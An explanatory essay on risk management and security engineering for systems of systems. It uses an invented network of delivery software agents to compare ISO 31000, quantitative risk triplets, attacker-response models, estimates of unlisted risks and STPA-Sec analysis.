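# Risk management and security engineering for systems whose risks are not known in advance

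## Systems of systems, unknown risks and unforeseen attacks

Risk management is the cycle of identifying risks, estimating their likelihood and consequences, treating them and monitoring the result. Security engineering is the design of systems that keep their stated properties under attack. Both aim to prevent harm, but risk managers start from a list of what could go wrong, while security engineers expect attackers to use methods nobody has listed. Security engineers have therefore had to look for defences that also work against unforeseen attacks.

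The difference matters when several organisations connect systems that each work as designed. A delivery network, for example, might consist of software agents, programs that act for their owners without asking for approval at every step. A bookshop's agent and a grocer's agent order deliveries, a courier firm's agent sells space in vans, and a payment company's agent holds customers' money until the parcels arrive. Each owner has tested its own agent and found that it works, but nobody has tested the combination for long, because the owners revise their agents without consulting one another and new firms keep joining. Nobody can list in advance what the combination may do.

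### What counts as a system of systems

Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems. Taken literally, the term would cover even a personal computer, since its processor, disk drive and monitor are all systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) narrows it with two tests. The components must have operational independence, meaning that each could still do useful work for its own customers if the whole were taken apart. They must also have managerial independence, meaning that separate managers acquired them and actually run them separately, at least partly for their own purposes. A missile's motor and sensor fail these tests, but the radars and missile batteries of an air defence network pass as long as no single authority buys and commands them all.

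Later authors usually use five characteristics and credit all of them to Maier. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, require all five: the two kinds of independence, geographic distribution (the members exchange only information), evolutionary development (the whole keeps changing as its members and surroundings change) and emergent behaviour (the whole does something that no member does alone). Their example is a group of drones that belong to different city councils and fly together to watch for floods. Each council sets its own drone's missions and may replace or retire it, so whoever plans the flood watch knows only partly which drones will be available and what they will be able to do.

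Maier (1998) argues against using geographic distribution as a test, because independently developed and commanded weapons on a single warship pose the same design problem as weapons spread over hundreds of square miles. The five characteristics describe systems of systems well, but the two kinds of independence define them. Managerial independence causes most of the difficulty in foreseeing risks, because a designer's understanding of the agents in the delivery network may be out of date within days.

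How much trouble a system of systems causes depends on how much control anyone has over the whole. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019) calls the members constituent systems and distinguishes four types of system of systems. (IEEE lists a 2026 edition as its successor.) Maier had proposed the directed, collaborative and virtual types. Judith Dahmann and Kristen Baldwin added the acknowledged type in 2008, from their work on US defence systems.

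| Type | Control over the whole | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs it for a set purpose, and the constituent systems normally serve that purpose | An integrated air defence network |
| Acknowledged | The whole has its own manager, goals and resources, but the constituent systems keep their owners and goals, and changes need agreement | The US Ballistic Missile Defense System |
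| Collaborative | The constituent systems take part more or less voluntarily in a purpose they have agreed on | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | A national economy |

The delivery network is closest to the virtual type. Its owners share little besides a message format, since the courier wants to fill its vans and the grocer wants fast delivery.

Builders sometimes put their system in the wrong row of this table, often because they overestimate their control over it. Maier traced many problems in developing systems of systems to this mistake. Builders who take a collaborative system for a directed one count on cooperation between organisations that does not come. If they take a virtual system for a collaborative one, they can expect surprises, because new purposes may arise in it at any time. The World Wide Web, for example, began as a way to exchange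 research information, and by 1998 people were already using it for commerce, politics and crime.

### Emergent behaviour

Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, define emergence by novelty: a behaviour of the whole is emergent if explaining it requires concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation. The behaviour need not be surprising. Cavalcante and colleagues include unexpectedness in their definition, and they acknowledge the resulting puzzle of how anyone could deliberately design a system to behave unexpectedly. Defining emergence by novelty avoids this puzzle and separates what a system does from what its designers knew, a distinction that risk analysts need.

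Some emergent behaviour is planned. Computers that must agree on the time can exchange clock readings, calculate a common value and correct their own clocks to match it. With at least 3*k* + 1 clocks, the system can keep a common time even if any *k* of them fail. Engineers build such ensembles to get this fault tolerance, which no single clock has.

Kopetz and colleagues illustrate the unwelcome counterpart, deadlock, with two kinds of booking program that share a record of money and a record of seats. Only one program can use each record at a time. One kind takes the money record and then the seat record, while the other takes them in the opposite order. Any number of programs of the same kind can run together indefinitely. When both kinds run together, however, one program may at some point hold the money record while waiting for the seat record, and another may hold the seat record while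 waiting for the money record. Both then wait forever, because neither releases the record it holds.

The same thing could happen in the delivery network. Suppose the payment company's agent handles one transaction at a time and the courier has one space left in its last van. The bookshop's agent opens a transaction and then requests the space. The grocer's agent has already reserved the space and is requesting to open a transaction. Each agent waits for the other. Neither is faulty, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

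Engineers can understand how a harm arises without being able to predict when it will occur. They have fully understood deadlock since about 1970, for example, but cannot say when a particular deadlock will happen. Each program follows its instructions deterministically, but if two programs make the same request at exactly the same instant, nobody can predict, even in theory, which one the hardware will handle first.

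When the parts of a system have separate owners, even explaining a failure can be difficult. According to an account quoted by Kopetz and colleagues, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost roughly 1,000 points in four and a half minutes on 6 May 2010, with no news to explain the fall. Shares in some prominent companies traded for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. Kopetz and colleagues hold that this "flash crash" is explainable in principle but that nobody can reconstruct it in practice, because no record gives the exact order of events and analysts lack access to the trading firms' algorithms. This ignorance comes partly from complexity and partly from the firms having had no reason to show anyone else how their programs worked.

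Kopetz and colleagues classify emergent behaviour for designers by whether it is expected and whether it is harmful. The troublesome class is unexpected, harmful behaviour. Deadlock was once in this class but no longer is, because every computing student now learns how to prevent it. Kopetz and colleagues do not think designers can learn to anticipate every harmful behaviour, because most systems of systems contain old or ready-made components that designers know very little about.

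### Three kinds of ignorance

However, "unexpected" is too broad a term. The people who run the delivery network can be ignorant of a coming harm in three ways, each of which calls for different defences.

The first case is an **unknown probability**. The owners know that the courier's agent may go offline on a busy evening. They can work out the consequences (orders pile up, groceries spoil) and arrange for a second courier to stand by, but they don't know how often the agent will go offline. They will be able to estimate this from records kept over time, although the estimate becomes less useful whenever the courier revises its agent.

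With an **unknown route**, the owners know the harm but not how it will come about. They know that deliveries could stop across the whole network, and deadlock is one way that could happen. Kopetz and colleagues describe another, from industrial alarm systems in which a sender repeats any message that isn't acknowledged in time. A serious fault sets off a shower of alarms, which slows the channel. The senders then repeat their messages, slowing it further until it collapses. Delivery agents that repeat unanswered orders could bring down their network in the same way. An owner who has written down both routes cannot tell how many remain, but can say what a stoppage looks like, and so can watch for one or put a barrier in front of it. An unforeseen attack also belongs here, because the designers did not anticipate the method, though they may know what it would damage.

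An **unknown harm** is a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Suppose the owners had listed everything they wanted to prevent: late, lost and stolen parcels, wrong charges, and leaked addresses. After a year, somebody notices that the agents have stopped offering deliveries to certain streets because each agent avoids unprofitable trips. Every parcel the network accepted arrived on time and intact, and nothing on the list has happened. Examples of unknown harms have to come from hindsight or, like this one, be invented, because once someone describes a harm, it can go on the list and only the ways it could come about remain unknown.

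The line between an unknown route and an unknown harm depends on how the owners worded their list. If one of them had written "some customers get worse service than others", the abandoned streets would have been an example of a known harm. A very general entry, such as "harm to customers", would not solve the problem, because nobody can build a barrier or an alarm from so vague a description. For practical purposes, a harm counts as known when someone has described it precisely enough to recognise it in time.

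This affects the remedy that Kopetz and colleagues recommend, an independent monitor that compares the state of the whole system with its intended state and reacts to any deviation. They argue that such a monitor could have prevented the flash crash by halting trade within less than a millisecond, without any knowledge of the trading algorithms. This approach works well when designers know the harm but not how it will arise. If the harm itself is unknown, the monitor works only if the harm disturbs something the designers chose to measure. For example, a monitor that tracks late parcels will not detect that people in some streets cannot order parcels at all.

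The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting past cases, as insurers do with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with similar cases, which leaves nothing to count. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and treats the loss as a cost of production, but a manufacturer deciding whether to expand has no such record.

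Knight's distinction concerns measurement, so it only partly fits the delivery network. An outage at the courier may start as an uncertainty and become a risk as records accumulate. A deadlock between two agents revised last week remains an uncertainty, because nobody has seen that pair before. But Knight's manufacturer can at least say what would count as success or failure. The owners who never thought of the abandoned streets could not have said even that, which was a more serious problem than lacking a probability.

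### Hazards, threats and attacks

Risk managers use "risk" more broadly than Knight did. To them, a risk is something that can go wrong, together with how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as worn brakes on a van. A threat is a person or event that could harm a system, and in security work it is usually a person with a motive. Carol Woody of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute defines a vulnerability as a weakness that lets an attacker get past security controls. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

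A vulnerability requires a flaw in the system, an attacker's access to the flaw, and the attacker's ability to exploit it, according to Woody (2017) in *Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems*. Woody puts average software at 6,000 defects per million lines of code and estimates that up to 5% of them are vulnerabilities, or as many as 300 per million lines. Joining a system of systems changes who can reach a flaw. A flaw in the courier's agent may do no harm for years while only the courier's staff can reach it. Once the courier joins the network, strangers can reach it too, and the flaw becomes a vulnerability even though the courier's code hasn't changed.

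Woody also points out that well-made components can form a highly insecure system if their designers made inconsistent assumptions. For example, the courier's agent might accept any change of address from a shop's agent because its designers assumed that the shop checks who is asking. The shop's agent might forward every request because its designers assumed that the courier checks. A thief could then redirect a parcel by asking the shop's agent to change the address.

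In both the thief's trick and the deadlock, sound parts combine into a harmful whole in a way that no designer considered, though only the first involves an attacker. Some defences may work in both cases. Maier observed that the Internet's distributed control relied on good intentions, which left it open to nodes that misbehave "either accidentally or deliberately". He also noted that algorithms robust against bad intentions existed, but network designers had not adopted them. Such a defence would stop both malicious and broken nodes. This is the best reason to look to security engineering for help with interactions that nobody foresaw.

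It leaves two questions open:

1. What must each discipline know beforehand about the harm, its routes and its probability?
2. Do methods that engineers developed against attackers carry over to interactions among independent systems when nobody is attacking?

The deadlock shows why the second question is hard. Security engineers can exclude a misbehaving node once they have a rule that defines misbehaviour, but the bookshop's agent and the grocer's agent were both doing what their owners had built them to do.

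## Why risk management needs a list of known risks

ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the risk management cycle for organisations of any size or sector. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2018) in 2023 and is now preparing a third. The comment period on the committee draft closed in March 2026.

### The cycle step by step

Suppose the payment company in the delivery network follows the standard. Before listing any risks, it decides what the exercise will cover and sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It might accept a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, but not a 5% chance.

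The next step is identification, in which the company's staff look for and describe anything that might help or hinder its objectives. For example, they write down that the courier's agent may go offline while the payment company is holding customers' money.

The staff then analyse each entry by estimating how likely it is, how much damage it would do and how well existing controls would limit that damage. Managers evaluate the entry by comparing these estimates with the criteria. They may leave things as they are, ask for more analysis, consider treatment or reconsider the objective.

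Treatment can mean giving up the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the event less likely, reducing its consequences, sharing the loss with an insurer or knowingly accepting the risk. The payment company might pay a second courier to stand by. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, managers treat it further. Staff keep monitoring the risk and its treatment, and the company eventually repeats the cycle.

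Setting the criteria is the only step that comes before listing the risks. Analysts then estimate the likelihood and cost of each listed risk, and managers rank the risks and spend money on the highest-ranked ones. If a risk is missing from the list, managers have no estimate to compare with the criteria. ISO (2009), the previous edition, states that identification should produce a comprehensive list because a risk missed at that stage "will not be included in further analysis". The identification clause of the 2018 edition lacks this sentence, but the later steps still work on whatever risks have been identified.

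ISO's best answer is to repeat the cycle, so that staff who miss a risk this year can add it to the list next year. The 2018 edition also advises them to look for signs of emerging risks and to consider the limits of their own knowledge. However, somebody still has to notice the risk, and often they notice it only because it has caused harm. A yearly review would also be out of date almost immediately in a network whose members revise their agents every week.

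The standard is more useful when the cause of a harm is unknown than when the harm itself is unknown. The 2009 edition recommends considering a wide range of consequences even when their cause is not evident, so the owners could list "deliveries stop across the whole network" without knowing how that might happen. They could then insure against a stoppage or train staff to take orders by telephone. They could not remove a cause that nobody had found, and their estimate of its likelihood would be little more than a guess. If nobody had thought of the harm, they would have no entry to work from.

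Companies often list their known risks in a risk register. According to *Managing the Development of Secure Systems*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, they rank the main risks to their financial performance and give each an owner, a senior manager who monitors it and chooses countermeasures. For example, the finance director might own exchange-rate risk. A risk missing from the register has no owner, so nobody is responsible for monitoring it or choosing countermeasures.

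Some harms in the delivery network could be missing from every company's risk register. ISO's 2009 definitions describe risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the agents that stopped serving certain streets were pursuing their owners' objectives. The residents lost their deliveries, but no company had much reason to record this as a risk to itself. Under the same definitions, the risk remaining after treatment can include unidentified risk, so managers who call the remaining risk acceptable are judging only the part they have listed.

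### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the list a mathematical form. In their view, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, which has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*. The three together make a triplet, and the risk *R* is the set of all *N* triplets:

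*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. Analysts should choose categories that don't overlap, so they never count the same event twice.

Kaplan and Garrick accept that risk, on this definition, depends on what the observer knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said no, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. He would not have miscalculated, since he had no reason to include a snake among his scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same information must assess a risk identically, but both will miss the snake if their information omits it.

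People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick find this misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". Under the first definition, a 1-in-100 annual chance of losing $200,000 and a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of losing $20 million both come to $2,000 a year, even though a small company might survive the first loss and be ruined by the second.

With several scenarios, multiplying each one's probability by its loss and adding up the results gives the expected loss, which is the average over many years. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. They draw it by ordering the scenarios from mildest to worst and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also considers the expected loss insufficient, because some decision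 makers care more about extreme losses than about the average.

Kaplan and Garrick then allow for doubt about the probabilities themselves. They distinguish an event's frequency, which is how often it would occur over many repetitions, from probability, which measures someone's confidence. An analyst who doesn't know how often the courier's agent will go offline can assign probabilities to several possible frequencies, replacing the single curve with a family of curves. The analyst can then revise those probabilities as records accumulate.

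This method deals well with an unknown probability, but only for scenarios that someone has described. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a residual category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, though analysts still have to find a probability for it.

Current practice still starts with the list. Paté-Cornell bases quantitative analysis on "a complete set of known failure scenarios", and the analyst's first task is to make it as complete as current knowledge allows. Analysts must also look for events that affect several components at once. A flood, for example, might disable both a machine and its backup, which makes a double failure much more likely than if the two failed independently.

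### What one missing scenario can cost

Invented figures for the delivery network show how much a gap in the list can matter. The owners have listed a flood in the courier's garage, a theft of money from the payment company and a fire in its data centre. They have missed a deadlock that would stop all deliveries in the week before Christmas. Losses are in thousands of dollars, and for simplicity at most one of these events can happen in a year.

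| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss | Chance of losing at least this much, without the deadlock | The same chance, with the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.0111 | 0.0131 |
| Theft | 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0031 |
| Deadlock (not listed) | 0.002 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| Fire | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The owners use their list to calculate an expected loss of 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. Someone who knew about the deadlock would add 20 and get 28, and would also see that a loss of at least 10,000 is 21 times as likely as the owners believe.

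If the owners divide their safety budget in proportion to expected loss, five-eighths goes to preventing theft, a quarter to fire and an eighth to floods. They spend nothing on the deadlock, which accounts for more than 70% of the total expected loss. Even if they eliminated all three listed risks, an expected loss of 20 would remain. More careful estimates of the listed risks would not reveal the problem either. If the owners had set every probability on the list at half its true value, correcting the mistake would raise the total for the listed risks only to 16.

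The gap can also reverse a decision. Kaplan and Garrick argue that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the costs and benefits of the option it belongs to. Suppose the owners earn 15 a year more by connecting their agents than by trading separately. Connecting them looks worthwhile if the expected loss is 8, but not if it is 28.

Preventing the deadlock might be cheap. The owners could require every agent to reserve space in a van before opening a transaction, so that no agent holds a transaction open while waiting for a van. This rule would be worth up to 20 a year, but nobody is likely to propose it without first thinking of the deadlock. The owners could not have calculated the 20 in advance either, because they would have had to list the deadlock as a risk before estimating its cost.

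### Attackers who respond to the defence

Estimates can also fail for risks that are on the list, if those risks come from people who choose their targets. Suppose that thieves attack the payment company once a year and succeed half the time. In the past, 90% of attacks have aimed at account A, which holds 100, and 10% at account B, which holds 90. The expected loss is

0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 90 = 49.5.

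The company then strengthens account A, so that only 10% of attacks on it succeed. If the thieves keep choosing their targets as before, the expected loss falls to

0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 90 = 13.5.

The company appears to have saved 36. But if every thief now attacks account B, the expected loss is 0.5 × 90 = 45, and the company has saved only 4.5. If half of those who would have attacked A move to B, the expected loss is 29.25. The company had listed both targets and knew exactly what share of attacks each had received, but it wrongly assumed that those shares would stay the same after it changed its defences.

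Anderson describes something similar in American telephone fraud, which followed a seven-year cycle. In any given year, fraudsters were usually doing serious damage to one of the regional telephone companies. That company would hire experts and get the fraud under control, and the fraudsters would move on to another company. Anderson also blames complacency, since companies gradually relaxed their controls once the fraudsters had left.

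The calculation for the two accounts multiplies the probability of an attack (the threat), the probability that it succeeds (the vulnerability) and the loss (the consequence). The US Department of Homeland Security used a method based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors. In the example, reducing the vulnerability of account A increased the threat to account B. Cox also argues that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that risks calculated this way do not add up properly, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget.

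Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that gives the defender the best result. Suppose the payment company could spend the same money on cutting the thieves' success rate to 30% at both accounts. If the thieves kept to their old proportions, the expected loss would be 29.7, compared with 13.5 from strengthening A alone. But if they choose the most profitable target, the expected loss is 30 with both accounts protected and 45 with only A protected, so the company should protect both.

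Barry Ezell and colleagues defended expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can learn the estimates and respond to them. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail, and carry out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely would then have no chance of happening. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

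Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can either reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or reduce the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Since B looks more promising to the attacker, a conventional analysis recommends defending against B alone.

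But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and if it won't, the attacker tries A. Defending against B alone then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Depending on what research is possible, the probability that the attacker chooses A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, and the defender may have no way of knowing which.

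Brown and Cox therefore advise defenders to consider every set of probabilities consistent with what they know, and to choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. This makes sense when defenders know the possible attacks but not their probabilities. It does not help with an unforeseen attack, because defenders cannot calculate the loss from a plan C that only the attacker has thought of.

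### Can cyber risk be managed away?

Ralph Langner, a consultant known for analysing the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, went further and rejected risk management for critical infrastructure altogether. He and Perry Pederson wrote *Bound to Fail* (2013) for the Brookings Institution after President Obama had ordered a new framework for protecting such infrastructure from cyberattacks. The order relied on risk management and voluntary participation by companies, and Langner and Pederson argued that both had already failed for more than a decade.

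Langner and Pederson argue that a sound risk assessment would have to identify every exploitable vulnerability, every potential attacker, and every cost of both an attack and its prevention. Any omission could make the result grossly wrong and mislead anyone using it to set priorities. New vulnerabilities can appear overnight, while industrial plants take a long time to change their equipment. They conclude that what security experts call risk is often just uncertainty, in much the same sense as Knight's.

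Langner and Pederson also object that risk management "frames the whole problem in business logic". Since nobody can measure the threat scientifically, a company can always call it minimal and avoid paying for protection. They want the government to set clear requirements, starting with new facilities. They think this is feasible because industrial control systems are simpler and change less often than office computer systems, and because most of their vulnerabilities come from how manufacturers designed them.

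The risk blog Exploring Possibility Space published a detailed reply that September, *Mr Langner is wrong. Risk management isn't 'bound to fail'* (2013). The post agrees that the risk management then in use had no record of success, but points out that no other approach had one either. It argues that better methods were under development, and that analysts can learn something useful about future attacks without knowing everything about them. They might not be able to predict what a particular attacker will do to a particular machine, but they could estimate how often certain patterns of attack will occur across many organisations. Every approach also has to set priorities, because nobody has unlimited money.

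The point about priorities is strong, and it would also apply to Langner and Pederson's requirements. In *ICS Security Risk*, a commentary on their paper, Dale Peterson accepts their criticism of risk management but is less convinced by their alternative. He worries that their refusal to separate critical systems from the rest could create a lot of work that does not improve security.

The reply is weaker on unknown risks. It cites predictive policing as proof that analysts can forecast what adversaries will do, but police forecast familiar crimes. Their forecasts show that analysts can estimate the probability of a listed risk, not that they can discover an attack missing from the list. The reply also sets too high a standard when it says that "bound to fail" would require proof that risk management violates some fundamental law of computing, because a method can fail persistently for more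 ordinary reasons.

Langner and Pederson's two complaints call for different remedies. Imagine a power company with a complete list of risks and correct probabilities. One attack has an annual probability of 0.001 and would cost the company 500 and everyone else 4,500. Protection costs 2 a year. Society's expected loss is 5 a year, so the protection is worth buying. But the company's share of that loss is only 0.5, so it doesn't buy the protection. A legal requirement or liability for the public's losses could change the company's decision, but a better risk analysis could not.

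A second company might want to protect the public whatever the cost but have overlooked a vulnerability. It will probably search harder than the first company, but it can't fix the vulnerability until somebody finds it. Langner and Pederson's points about incomplete lists and new vulnerabilities apply to the second company, and their point about companies dismissing the threat applies to the first. Ignorance also makes the threat easier to dismiss, because a manager who wants to save money can choose a low estimate when nobody can show that it is wrong.

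Langner's later evidence is mostly about incentives. Langner, who was promoting his own framework, estimated in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Expert Proposes New Framework For ICS/SCADA Security* that 95% of critical infrastructure operators had no dedicated security professional for their control systems. If this is roughly right, it is weak evidence about whether risk management can find unknown risks, because most operators had hardly anyone looking for them.

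The better measurements hoped for in the reply have been slow to arrive. More than a decade later, the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* found that security evaluations still relied on fragments of direct evidence and on checks that developers had followed approved procedures, which is not enough against sophisticated attackers.

Government requirements would help with some unknown risks as well as with incentives. If a regulator made manufacturers remove a known type of weakness from every control system, nobody would need to predict who might exploit it or how often. The regulator would still have to know which weakness to prohibit. That would be harder in the delivery network, where the agents change constantly and a weakness may exist only when certain agents work together. In the case of the redirected parcel, an inspector could have approved the shop's agent and the courier's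 agent separately without finding the weakness.

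## How risk management allows for risks missing from the list

Risk analysts have known for decades that their lists are incomplete. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the danger from nuclear power plants by working through possible accidents. Critics replied that there are infinitely many possible accidents, so any finite analysis must leave some out, and that they were worried about the ones left out.

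Kaplan and Garrick thought the critics had a valid point but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A country that decides against reactors has to do something else, and an analysis of that alternative will also be incomplete. Incompleteness by itself therefore cannot be a reason to choose one option over another.

This is a fair answer to someone who rejects reactors merely because the analysis has a gap, but some options have larger gaps than others. If the bookshop has sent parcels through ordinary couriers for 50 years and its agent has been in the delivery network for only one, the shop has had far more time to discover what can go wrong with the couriers. Kaplan and Garrick's own method of estimating the gap shows how much the difference in experience matters.

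### Estimating the residual category

Analysts have to assign a probability to the residual category, which covers scenarios nobody has thought of, as they do for any other entry on the list. Kaplan and Garrick point out that analysts can always use the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet as evidence, because otherwise it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, shows how much this fact should change the probability.

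They give no figures, but a simple case is easy to work out. Let *f* be the chance that an unlisted event happens in any one year. Suppose that before looking at the records, the owners consider every value of *f* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Statisticians call this starting assumption a uniform prior. The owners then learn that 50 comparable years have passed without an unlisted event. If *f* were 1%, such a run would have a 61% chance of happening. If *f* were 10%, the chance would be only 0.5%. Bayes' theorem tells the owners to weight each value of *f* by the chance of the run, which is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰, and the weighted average is their estimate for next year:

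∫ *f*(1 − *f*)⁵⁰ d*f* ÷ ∫ (1 − *f*)⁵⁰ d*f* = 1/52, or about 2%,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After *n* years without an unlisted event, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). After a single year it is 1/3.

Kaplan and Garrick count the experience of all similar plants, so the 50 years could come from ten similar networks running for five years each. But somebody has to judge which networks are similar enough, and that judgement affects the answer as much as the arithmetic does.

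With only one year of records, the starting assumption largely determines the answer. If the owners had ruled out any value of *f* above 10% and considered the rest equally plausible, they would get about 5% after one year instead of 33%. After 50 years, both assumptions give about 2%.

Under the uniform prior, the bookshop's old arrangement has a 2% chance of an unlisted event next year, compared with 33% for the network. Both analyses are incomplete, as Kaplan and Garrick said, but a gap this large gives the shop a reason to prefer the old arrangement.

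A more serious weakness is that analysts add every surprise to the list as soon as it happens, so the residual category never contains anything that has occurred. If a network has suffered a new kind of failure every year for 50 years, all 50 are now on the list, and none of the scenarios still missing from it has ever occurred. The formula gives 2%, although the owners have been surprised every year. The calculation is reasonable only if the owners wrote the list first and then counted the years in which nothing outside it happened.

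### Counting past surprises

Owners can use past surprises to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. With the Good-Turing estimate, they divide the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the network has had 100 incidents and 12 of them are of types seen only once, the chance is about 12%. The method goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

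Of the 100 incidents, 12 are of a type that occurs only once in the record, so each of those would have looked new to someone who knew only about the other 99. If the next incident comes from the same mixture as the first 100, it should look new about 12% of the time. In the network that had a different failure every year, all 50 types have occurred once, so the estimate is 100%. That is too high to take literally, but it is a much better warning than 2%.

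The 2% is the chance of an unlisted event within a year, while the 12% is the chance that any one incident is of a new type. The owners of a network with 20 incidents a year should therefore expect about two new types. The result also depends on how they sort their incidents. If they file every late parcel under "delay", they will have few types and new ones will be rare, but if they file late parcels by cause, many causes may appear only once.

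Both methods assume that conditions stay the same. A reactor that runs for 50 years with the same design provides 50 years of evidence about that design. When the courier revises its agent, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies, and nobody can say how much. An attacker might also choose an approach because it has never appeared in the record. Both methods also count only the events that people notice. During the year when the agents had stopped serving certain streets unnoticed, the owners would have recorded no unlisted event.

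Even a good estimate would give the owners little help in deciding what to do. In the earlier example, their listed risks had an expected loss of $8,000 a year. A 2% chance of an unlisted event adds about $2,000 if the event costs as much as the flood ($100,000) and about $385,000 if it costs as much as the fire ($20 million). The estimate would not help them choose between these figures. They also could not tell whether to spend money on a second courier, a larger cash reserve or a better lock, because each helps against only some events. They can learn roughly how much to distrust their list, which might persuade them to postpone joining the network or to keep some money uncommitted.

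Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis, but was mostly concerned with risks that analysts could have examined. Analysts know how to study accidents that affect several reactors at once, or a plant whose roads and power lines have failed, but often leave them out because regulations don't require them. Garrick traced the loss of cooling at Fukushima's Unit 1 in 2011 to a failure to understand how the valves' safety logic would work under degraded conditions. The valves were familiar equipment, so this kind of gap calls for a wider search, which an estimate of the residual category cannot replace.

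### Searching from losses instead of threats

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed starting a security analysis with the losses that must be prevented, whereas analysts often start by asking who might attack and how. Their method, STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), extends a safety method that Leveson had developed earlier. A team of security, operations and subject experts first agrees on these losses. It then looks for states of the system in which they could occur, and asks what would let the system get into those states. There are usually far fewer unacceptable losses than ways of causing them, so the team starts with a short list that it can check.

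The team next draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The diagram can include people, companies and regulators as well as machines. Every controller acts on a model of the thing it controls, and if that model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even when it is working properly.

In the delivery network, one such command is the payment agent's instruction to release a customer's money to the shop. The loss to prevent is a customer paying for a parcel that never comes, and the dangerous state is one in which the shop has the money and the customer has no parcel. The payment agent learns about deliveries only through messages from the courier's agent. The team considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

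- The agent gives the command when it should not. It releases the money although the parcel has not arrived.
- The agent fails to give the command when it should. The parcel has arrived, but the shop is still waiting for its money.
- The agent gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It might release the money when the van leaves the depot.
- An action stops too soon or goes on too long. Releasing money takes only a moment, so the team applies this to the hold on the money. The hold might expire after seven days while the van is stuck in snow.

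The team then looks for causes. The agent would wrongly release the money only if its records showed that the parcel had arrived. The courier's agent might report "delivered" when it hands a parcel to a subcontractor. The courier might reuse parcel numbers, so that a message about last month's parcel matches this month's. Or a dishonest shop might forge the message. The team doesn't consider whether somebody meant to cause harm until this stage.

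The team can now set a constraint that the agent must not release the money until the customer has confirmed the delivery with a code. This stops all three mistakes, as well as causes the team never thought of, if they work through a false delivery message. Stopping a fourth person's trick for stealing the codes would require another constraint.

A team might discover the deadlock in the same way, by asking what happens if an agent keeps a transaction open too long. Its diagram would need to include both shops' agents, the payment company and the last space in the van. The team would probably not discover the abandoned streets, because nobody has listed that loss, so none of the agents' commands there lead to a loss on the list. STPA-Sec is therefore a good way to look for new ways a harm could happen, but only if somebody has already recognised the harm.

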